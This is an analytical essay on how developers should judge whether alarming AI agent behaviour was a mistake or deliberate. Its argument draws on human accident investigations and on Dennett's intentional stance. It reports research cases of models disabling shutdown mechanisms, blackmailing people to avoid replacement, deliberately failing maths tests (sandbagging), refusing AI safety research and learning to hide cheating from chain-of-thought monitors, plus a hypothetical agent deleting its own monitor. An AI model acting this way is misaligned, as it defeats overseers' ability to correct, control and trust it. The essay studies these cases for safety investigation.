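In a reply attached to the American report, the Egyptian aviation authority complained that the NTSB had decided far too early that the act was deliberate. Within two days of recovering the flight recorders, officials were leaking and discussing their contents. An early translation had the first officer saying "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a man preparing to die. The investigators later changed this to "I rely on God", which the Egyptian authority said people in Egypt often say when starting an everyday task.

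The Egyptians also said that this theory had kept the NTSB from looking properly for mechanical faults. By their account, the NTSB refused to have the rivets in the plane's bellcranks examined until they insisted. Bellcranks are levers in the system that moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the plane up or down. US regulators later found that a routine inspection could miss a broken bellcrank and ordered extra checks on 767s. The Egyptian team argued that the plane would have dived in a similar way if two of the devices that drive the elevators had failed. But the aviation journalist David Learmount reported that the team conceded it could not confirm such a failure.

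The NTSB's explanation of the dive is more convincing. A broken bellcrank would not explain why the first officer cut the engines to idle in level flight, or why he showed no surprise when the plane began to fall. But the Egyptians' complaint about the search has some merit. The weakness in the 767 needed fixing whether or not it contributed to this crash, and investigators who thought they already had a culprit had less reason to look for it. Neither country was neutral, since the airline belonged to the Egyptian state and Boeing is American.

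### Two accusations that were wrong

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office tended to blame the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

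Fujitsu's staff kept records of bugs in Horizon, some of which could create false shortfalls, and sub-postmasters kept reporting losses they could not explain. But the Post Office maintained that Horizon was reliable, so its investigators focused on proving dishonesty. Many sub-postmasters recalled a helpline telling them that nobody else was having this problem, which made each complaint look like an isolated excuse. The law made things worse, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

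A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, eventually exposed the problem by suing the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more at once.

The Post Office blamed people because it trusted its own system, and an AI developer could make the same mistake with a model. A developer that is sure its test environment was set up properly will read an agent's strange behaviour there as deliberate, and may miss an operational failure such as a wrong network setting.

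The case against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk began with a baby's death at a children's hospital in The Hague in September 2001. Her colleagues had noticed that she was often on duty when patients died or needed resuscitation. The hospital went to the police, and staff searched the records for other suspicious incidents. A statistical expert told the court that the chance of a nurse being present at so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. She received a life sentence in 2003, and the following year an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

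The suspicion had shaped the figures. Doctors had originally put most of the deaths down to natural causes, and staff reclassified them as suspicious partly because de Berk had been there. The expert had also multiplied the results from different wards, a method that makes almost any nurse look guilty if she has worked in enough places. Other statisticians later corrected for these problems and for ordinary differences between nurses, and got odds closer to one in a few dozen. The children's ward had recorded slightly more deaths in the three years before she arrived than in her three years there.

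The appeal court said it did not rely on the statistics. It accepted medical evidence that someone had poisoned the baby with digoxin, a heart drug, and reasoned that once it had proof of some murders it needed less for the others. An error in the first finding would therefore weaken the rest. Metta de Noo, a doctor, and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, campaigned to have the evidence re-examined. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, new experts found no convincing sign of poisoning, and a court acquitted de Berk in April 2010.

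De Berk and Shipman both came under suspicion because too many patients seemed to be dying around them. In Shipman's case, Reynolds compared deaths at two practices over the same three months, whereas de Berk's hospital counted incidents it had picked out after it suspected her. An engineer reviewing an agent's logs could repeat the hospital's error by searching for bad behaviour only in the logs of a model she already distrusts. To find out whether the behaviour is unusual, she would have to run the same search on the logs of other models doing similar work.

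### Do these practices suit AI models?

People at AI labs have the same reasons to keep quiet as people anywhere else. In the overnight example, perhaps only one engineer knows that she hurriedly gave the agent permission to delete the monitor. If she expects to lose her job over it, she may leave that out of her account. The people who trained the model also have a reason to keep quiet, since a finding that it knowingly removed its monitor may reflect badly on their work. Not blaming staff is therefore useful whatever the model did, and it could even make them more willing to report a knowing violation by the model.

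This doesn't mean the lab should be blameless towards the model. The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic has appealed to blameless culture in connection with its own incidents. A model does not fear for its job, and its developer can log every command without waiting for the model to report what it did. Google can also assume good intentions partly because it chose its engineers and has worked alongside them. But an investigation into a model's behaviour often has to find out whether the model was acting as its developer would want.

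Punishment might still affect how much a model reveals, because developers can train models on judgments of their past behaviour. Suppose a lab penalises the agent heavily when it writes in its reasoning that the security team would object, and lightly when the deletion looks like an honest mistake. Training would then favour models whose reasoning looks innocent, whatever they do. In an experiment reported in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

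The result resembles Allspaw's cycle, in which punishment makes information scarcer. Leniency would not solve the problem here, because training that penalises apparent mistakes lightly still rewards a model for appearing to have made one. A lab that wants to use the model's written reasoning as evidence would do better not to train the model on verdicts about that reasoning.

The substitution test is easier to apply to models than to people in one respect, because a lab can run it. The lab can give the same task, files and permissions to several other models and see which delete the monitor. If they all do, the instructions may well be at fault. But in Reason's test the substitute is a well-motivated colleague, and models trained in similar ways may share a flaw. Giving the task to a competent human engineer too would help distinguish misleading instructions from a shared flaw.

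Aviation's division of labour should transfer more easily, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent fears anything. A lab could have its engineers repair the faulty setup while a separate team investigates any suspected knowing violation. The independence that Annex 13 requires would be harder to copy, because an AI developer has a product to sell and usually investigates its own model, much as the Manchester police reviewed their own detective.

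## Can a model intend anything, and what does the intentional stance add?

A developer that labels the overnight deletion a knowing violation claims that the agent knew something and acted against it. Some philosophers doubt that a language model can know or intend anything. If they are right, "mistake" is also hard to justify, at least when it implies a false belief, because a system without beliefs can't have a false one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and seeing how well that predicts what it does. This lets us use such words about machines without first settling what goes on inside them.

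### A chess computer from three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She can choose from three strategies, which he calls stances.

Using the physical stance, she would predict the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, tracing the electricity through the circuits until the machine printed its answer. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance when something has broken, for instance to predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

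From the design stance, she ignores the hardware and assumes every part works as designed. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions and arrive at the same move. Dennett points out in *True Believers* (1981) that people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing or caring whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery.

A chess player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player. She works out what information it has about the board and what it is trying to achieve, then predicts that it will make the move that best serves those goals. Dennett thought this was a human opponent's best hope of winning, because the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

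An engineer can take the same stances toward the overnight agent. She takes the design stance when she traces the deletion to a wrong permission setting, and the intentional stance when she asks what the agent thought the program was. Dennett sees no inconsistency in switching between them.

The intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives predictions that are hard to get any other way. Dennett himself uses the lectern in his lecture room to raise the worry that, without this limit, everything would count as a believer. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it won't move. But everybody already knew it wouldn't move, and the beliefs were made up to fit. By 1981 Dennett was willing to say that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity really is a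 believer. An incident investigator needs only his weaker claim from 1971, that one can explain and predict such a system by ascribing beliefs to it.

### When the prediction fails

The intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed, so its predictions can fail where the design is poor. It also can't predict a breakdown, which Dennett thinks only the physical stance can do. When a person does something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear or notice something, or that we were wrong about their goals, and only then question their rationality. If the irrational behaviour continues, explanations in terms of belief become increasingly cumbersome, and we eventually return to the design stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what anyone suggests. The attendant has stopped looking for the patient's reasons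 and just uses the pattern.

A simple rule may predict some model misbehaviour better than any account of what the model believed or wanted. Suppose, for example, that the overnight agent deletes every file whose name ends in "_old", whatever the file contains and whatever the instructions say. The deletion would still count as a mistake, but there would be no false belief to correct, so better documentation wouldn't help.

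In other cases, such as when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Dennett (1991) goes further in *Real Patterns*. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out a different set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years and attribute their occasional failures to noise. Yet they can disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones, who predicted she wouldn't, can reasonably count it as one more failure of a generally reliable scheme, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner.

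In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Incident teams could disagree in a similar way. One engineer might think that an agent is obedient and made an error on the night it deleted the monitor, while her colleague thinks that it removes monitors when it can and erred on the nights it left the monitor alone.

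Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. One sign of a bad interpretation is that its defender needs increasingly elaborate excuses. He imagines someone insisting that a woman didn't know a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, then explaining that belief by some fantasy she was having, and so on.

### Charity about competence and charity about motives

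Dennett, like the philosopher Donald Davidson, holds that to interpret someone at all, you have to assume that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though it has little to do with kindness. Dennett turns it into a rule that we should attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. For example, if a man was awake and watching while somebody loaded a gun, hardly anyone will believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded.

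Now suppose that the overnight agent opened the monitoring program before deleting it, and the first line of the file explains what the program is for. An investigator who follows Dennett's rule presumes that the agent is competent, and so concludes that it deleted the program deliberately, knowing what it was for. Hanlon's razor is charitable about motives instead, and suggests that the agent overlooked the line and deleted the program by mistake.

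The two kinds of charity sometimes agree. If the agent never opened the file, ignorance explains the deletion without making the agent irrational, so both kinds favour a mistake. Interpretive charity can also favour a mistake when the agent had opened the file. Dennett also says to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose. An agent built to serve its developer ought to want what the developer wants, and if we attribute that desire to it, the deletion makes sense only if the agent misunderstood something. An interpreter can therefore treat the agent as rational either by assuming it knew less or by attributing a different goal to it.

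A single act can't show whether to revise the beliefs or the desires we attribute to someone. A man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining, but only if we assume he wants to stay dry. Dennett accepts this circularity and looks for evidence outside it, such as regularities in behaviour.

Error becomes a less plausible explanation for the same misbehaviour as models improve. "It missed the first line" is easy to believe of a model that often loses track of what it has read, but much harder to believe of one that reliably finds a single wrong line in a large codebase. Models' abilities are uneven, though, so the engineer should check this particular ability. A developer that presumes error with equal confidence for every generation of models ignores their improvement.

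### Turning a motive into a prediction

Investigators can test a suspected motivation by changing the circumstances. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes what it calls an "intentional-stance-like view", on which a motivation is a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. Its investigators suspected that Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the code check because fixing the errors was too much work. If so, the model should bypass the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did.

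The same method works for the overnight deletion. Suppose the company has two explanations. On the clutter explanation, the agent wanted a faster service and thought the program was a useless leftover. On the escape explanation, it knew the program was recording its commands and wanted the recording to stop. Both explanations predict the original deletion, so the engineers rerun the task, changing one thing at a time.

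| What the engineers change | Prediction if the agent took the program for clutter | Prediction if the agent wanted to escape monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions explain what the program does and that the security team needs it | Leaves it alone | Deletes it, or disables it less visibly |
| The program no longer slows the service, and the agent can see this | Leaves it alone | Deletes it |
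| The program still slows the service, but a notice says that nobody can collect its records any more | Deletes it | Leaves it alone |

If the agent leaves the program alone in the first two versions and deletes it in the last, the clutter explanation has predicted all three results correctly and the escape explanation none. Someone could still defend the escape explanation by saying that the agent suspected a trap twice and then distrusted the notice, but this defence needs a new excuse for each failure. So does defending the clutter explanation against the opposite results. Its defender would have to assume that the agent misread clear instructions, then deleted a harmless program for no reason, then spared the one program it should have considered clutter.

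This sets a higher standard for "adequately explained" in Hanlon's razor. A mistake explains the deletion adequately if it also predicts what the agent does when the circumstances change, and a motive has to meet the same standard. Real agents don't behave identically on every run, so the engineers would compare how often the agent deletes the program in each version.

### A formal definition of intention

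Several researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to software. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), but object that it allows an agent to intend an outcome it cannot influence.

Their own basic idea is that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but he did not intend that, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

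For the overnight agent, the alternative action is leaving the program alone. Write U for how good a result is by the agent's own lights. The agent intended an outcome if

U(delete) ≤ U(leave, with the outcome guaranteed).

Suppose that the clutter agent gives 10 points to a fast service and no points to stopping the recording. Deleting the program is then worth 10 points, and leaving it is worth nothing. If the service were going to be fast anyway, leaving the program would also be worth 10, so the agent intended to speed up the service. If the recording were going to stop anyway, leaving the program would still be worth nothing, so the agent did not intend to stop the recording. An escape agent that gives 10 points to being unobserved and none to speed intended to stop the recording, but not to speed up the service. Each of the last two rows of the table tests one of these outcomes by making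 it certain whether or not the agent deletes the program.

Agents can also have several reasons for an action, so Ward and colleagues allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, as long as no smaller set would be enough. Suppose an agent gives 5 points to speed and 5 to being unobserved. If only one is guaranteed whatever the agent does, leaving the program in place is worth 5 points and deleting it is worth 10. If both are guaranteed, the two actions are equally good, so the agent intended both outcomes. Such an agent would delete the program in both of the last two versions of the task, so if the engineers changed only one thing at a time, they might conclude that neither speed nor being unobserved was the reason. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

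The definition depends on what the agent believes, which nobody can observe directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every change in its situation and does not stick with an action when another would serve it equally well. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

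In one demonstration, a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. The model tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model tells him to chew the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek medical help.

### Intending harm and knowing about it

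A knowing violation can be a side effect, like Bob's destruction of the car. An agent that deletes the monitor for speed, knowing that the security team would object, has the same 10 points for speed as the clutter agent, so by this definition it did not intend to stop the recording either. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining direct intent, which excludes foreseen side effects. A developer could therefore truthfully write that its agent "did not intend to disable oversight" even if the agent had committed a knowing violation.

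Only the first row of the table, where the instructions explain what the program is for, can distinguish these two agents. Given that explanation, an agent that had misunderstood should stop, while one that knew all along may carry on. The last two rows can't distinguish them because both agents want speed and nothing else.

This is also the hardest result to interpret, as another GPT-4 demonstration shows. A user asks the model to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it does. When he adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the original translation was a mistake. Or it may have recognised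 them from the start, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

If explaining the monitor to the overnight agent stops the deletions, the agent may have learned something new, or the reminder may have changed its priorities. To tell which, the engineers would need separate evidence of what the agent believed, such as what it wrote when it first opened the file.

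### Do language models have beliefs and desires at all?

Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, think that successful prediction settles the matter. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) formulation, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If this is right, and a desire to escape explains the overnight agent's actions better than the alternatives, there is no further question of whether it "really" wanted to escape.

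Attributing goals to a model is appealing because it can help explain the model's behaviour. For example, the initial description of one language agent in a simulated town gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that without that goal, little connects the agent's many conversations during the day or explains why the party gradually takes shape.

Other defences draw on more than prediction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine language models' internal states as well as their dispositions to act. They consider several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something in the world, and argue that the models satisfy key conditions of each.

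On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. A developer could accept this and still use the table, because it compares predictions about whether a program gets deleted and doesn't depend on the agent's words meaning anything. But the developer would have to be more careful about reading the agent's log as testimony.

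#### Role-play

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, has warned against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for language models. He has also argued that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character. On this view, "the agent wanted to escape" might be true in the way that "Hamlet wants revenge" is true, whatever the actor playing him wants.

Even if the agent is playing a role, its commands delete real files. If the model reliably plays a character that removes its monitors, the company needs the same defences as it would against a model that "really" wants to remove them. Role-play is more useful as a rival explanation with its own predictions. If the agent was acting out a story about a rogue AI, the deletions should become rarer when the engineers remove whatever made the situation resemble such a story. They have good reason to try this because models readily take a description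 of a situation as an instruction to play a part, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025).

Shanahan's view limits how far a finding about motive generalises. If the motive belongs to a character the model plays, it may disappear when the same model gets different instructions, and another may appear. An incident report should therefore attribute the motive to the model only in the setting that the investigators tested.

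#### Inconsistency

A model may give different answers to different users, or to the same question when it is worded differently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions this as a reason to doubt that models have beliefs, but treats the matter as largely empirical.

Smolin and Wilder tested how well attributing a degree of belief to a model predicts its answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 differently framed questions about the same unknown fact. The models had to give a probability in some questions and make a decision or a bet in others. The researchers then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this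 number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that capable models are consistent enough for talk of belief to be useful, at least on questions with two possible answers. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers often told the models what to aim for. An investigator could use a similar method to estimate how confident the overnight agent was that the program was a monitor. But Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs change noticeably as they reason, so an estimate from a fresh copy of the model may not match what the agent believed when it issued the command.

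Consistent answers also don't guarantee a unified agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model could be "split-brained", with one circuit driving an act while another represents it as wrong. There may be no definite answer to whether such a model "knew" it was violating its developer's wishes, much as Dennett says of people who deceive themselves. In that case, a report on the misbehaviour should describe the conflict, since classifying it as either error or intent would hide it.

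#### Anthropomorphism

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance leads people to assume instinctively that anything they can converse with has beliefs, feelings and even consciousness. According to the paper, this assumption is strictly false for language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them.

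The first complaint is about an instinct, but Dennett was recommending a method. He admitted that ascribing beliefs to unfamiliar creatures is a kind of anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action, without assuming that the creatures are conscious or share human feelings or inclinations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, also hold that a model could have beliefs and desires without being conscious. The engineers can therefore conclude that the agent deleted the program to avoid being recorded, without implying that it resented the recording or deserves blame.

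Readers may still infer those things, because "The agent wanted to escape its monitor" sounds like a story about a prisoner. A developer can reduce this risk by including the evidence in the same sentence, for example, that the agent deleted the program even when this did not speed up the service, and left it alone when nobody could collect its records.

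## How often has alarming model behaviour turned out to be a mistake?

A developer that presumes error before investigating assumes that most alarming behaviour turns out to be a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* supports that assumption. The post lists ten examples and reports that researchers who looked closely at concerning behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The last column of the table shows whether each example meets the narrow definition of a mistake, which requires that the model did not recognise the act as harmful or unwanted.

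| What the model did | The post's explanation | A mistake in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained fake, defamatory claims about Anthropic | It took the claims for an attack, which training had taught it to ignore | Probably |
| Claude models refused to help with some AI safety research | They may have suspected a trick to make them break their rules | Probably |
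| Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that users would not endorse | Its drive to finish the task outweighed the risk | No, closer to recklessness |
| Models facing deletion blackmailed people | Part of the prompt pushed them towards drastic action | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It often saw the test as a puzzle, or as a simulation without consequences | Unclear |
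| Models disabled a shutdown mechanism | They were unsure whether the task or the shutdown came first | Disputed |
| Gemini models recognised a test for a particular bad action, then took that action | They were responding to the test | Unclear, but deliberate |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool | The tool had stopped working, and nobody had told it what to do then | Probably |
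| Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's maths by writing it a better prompt, and put the answers to the practice questions in the prompt | Poor judgement | Probably |
| DeepSeek R1 failed a maths test on purpose | It read a document as an instruction to do badly | Probably |

By this count, five or six of the ten were probably mistakes. The word "benign" in the post covers more than mistakes. The explanation given for Claude Mythos Preview would fit an overnight agent that noticed the monitor might be a safeguard and deleted it anyway to finish the job.

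Some of the likely mistakes also rest on thin evidence. The refusals first came up when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, but two of the three models frequently refused to help, citing concerns such as their involvement in their own training. Anthropic later looked at similar refusals and suggested a different reason, that the model may have suspected a trick.

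Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying in the answers once it had to note after every turn whether it risked doing so. According to the post, the model had simply not thought about the problem. But a reminder can also change a model's priorities, as one may have done when GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for explosives.

### The disabled shutdown mechanism

In July 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to turn them off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, warned it that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs and carried on with the problems.

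Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the program. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its problems. So Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". One model, codex-mini, still prevented it in 47 percent of runs.

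Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test in which the model triggered the shutdown itself by asking for the next problem, and they counted anything else it did at that point as non-compliance, even looking around first. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Instructions | Complied immediately |
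|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warned of a shutdown and told to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Told to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The instructions that worked for Gemini also stopped o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from resisting shutdown in 500 runs each. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced replacement. Gemini's reasoning suggested another explanation. In 89 percent of the runs in which it ignored the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test is better evidence about the risk of accidents than about misalignment, though they could not rule out a mild preference for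 survival.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But they said the DeepMind instruction had not stopped the resistance in every model they tried. They also pointed out that, with so many possible prompts, somebody can always find one that stops a given behaviour.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the models may have worked out that a shutdown would stop them finishing, and been willing to prevent it until somebody gave them a strong enough order. Safety researchers worry about this because a model can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody turns it off. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he was much less afraid of a model whose goals come from its instructions, since its users can also instruct it to put shutdown first.

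The reanalysis shows that a survival drive isn't needed to explain the sabotage, but not that every act of sabotage was a mistake. Confusion is plausible for Gemini, which thought it might be in a puzzle, but much less plausible for codex-mini, whose instructions dealt with the conflict explicitly. Another commenter suspected that training had taught the OpenAI models to act as if finishing tasks earned them marks. He rewrote the prompt to offer the models points for allowing the shutdown, and they resisted in at most one run in 100. If he is right, training caused the sabotage, and it counts as misalignment on Shah and colleagues' broad test even if the models never recognised that anyone would object.

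Resistance also seems far from universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Blackmail

In a well-known family of tests, a model facing deletion or replacement learns from an email that an employee is having an affair, and sometimes threatens to reveal it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites two studies that cast doubt on the apparent explanation, self-preservation.

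Hopman and colleagues noticed that the prompt included an instruction to analyse the model's situation and what it meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed this instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues studied the models' written reasoning and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed.

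An investigator who saw only the original result would have overestimated how readily the model blackmails people. But neither study shows that the model made a mistake. The instruction asked it to think about its goals, and did not tell it that blackmail was acceptable. Without that instruction, it still resorted to blackmail in almost one run in five. To call this a mistake, investigators would need evidence that the model didn't realise its developer would object, which a lower blackmail rate doesn't provide.

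### The maths test that DeepSeek R1 failed on purpose

DeepSeek R1's case comes closer to a real misunderstanding. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave R1 ten easy arithmetic questions and a document stating that if it scored above 50 percent, the developers would not deploy it and would train it to forget arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score had the bad consequences, it did badly in only about 1 percent, so it could do the sums.

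Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging, and it looks like an attempt to avoid retraining. But R1's reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a high or low score. In one run, the reasoning went from questioning whether the model was supposed to avoid being too good at arithmetic to concluding, "The goal is to be deployed." That goal could be the user's or the model's own.

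To find out, the researchers tried to remove the confusion without removing the threat. In one change, they moved the warning into a log of edits to the document. The log explained that the policy still applied but that the developers had not meant the model to see it. A model that wanted to avoid retraining would still have had reason to fail, but a model trying to please the user would not. Their changes reduced sandbagging to 4.2 percent in R1, and from 31.6 percent to zero in o3.

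This is good evidence of a misunderstanding, at least for R1. However, when the researchers tried a simpler change, telling R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still sandbagged in 34.9 percent of runs. In some of these, it repeated their statement and then argued that it had to do badly to be deployed. Singh and colleagues think R1 gave the document more weight than the clarification, but a developer reading only those runs could reasonably suspect a motive.

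Researchers disagree about how to explain o3's behaviour. Some who had tested o3 in a similar setting replied that it sandbagged when a high score would affect its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it would have other consequences. The pattern held even when the prompt did not mention deployment, so they argue that confusion can't explain all of it. The R1 investigators, who could not see o3's full reasoning, accepted that their evidence about o3 was far from conclusive.

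### Apes and AI scheming

These reanalyses fit a wider complaint about research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unwittingly prompted the signs, and that Nim strung signs together without grammar until he got what he wanted.

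Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, use vague theories, and describe models in language that assumes intent. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves.

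They object that the story in the shutdown tests makes ordinary behaviour sound sinister. If a prompt asks a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better, the model may waver between the two, as it does between finishing a task and shutting down. Nobody would call wavering over desserts a threat to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of claims that models scheme is strong, but it gives little support to a presumption of error. They say the methods are too weak for strong claims either way, and they accept some of the alarming results. For instance, they agree that o3 was cheating in the chess study when it tried to rewrite the position on the board, which it did in 74 percent of games. Their standards also apply to innocent explanations. An investigator who keeps editing a prompt until the bad behaviour stops, then concludes that the model was confused,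 has shown little more than someone who picks out the most sinister transcript.

### Are failures systematic or erratic?

A different approach is to ignore motives and measure how consistently models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers are scattered, the error comes from variance. The researchers split the total error into these two parts and measured the share that comes from variance:

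error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures became more erratic the longer the models reasoned or acted. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic.

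Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, that is a reason to expect fewer determined saboteurs. But behaviour can be erratic without being mistaken. Suppose the overnight agent faces the same task many times and deletes the monitor in a fraction *p* of the runs. If a deletion counts as 1 and leaving the monitor alone, which the company wants, counts as 0, then the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that deletes the monitor in one run out of ten scores 0.9, whether it was confused or knew what it was doing.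 By the same arithmetic, removing one instruction from the blackmail prompt raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.14 to 0.82, but that change doesn't show what the model knew.

A consistent error can also be unintentional, such as when an agent misreads the same badly written file in every run. The study also used tasks with a clear right answer, where the researchers thought training had rewarded roughly the right behaviour. They expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong behaviour.

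### METR's catalogue of incidents

The evidence on the other side includes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compiled the list and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so most of the staged scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues criticise would not qualify.

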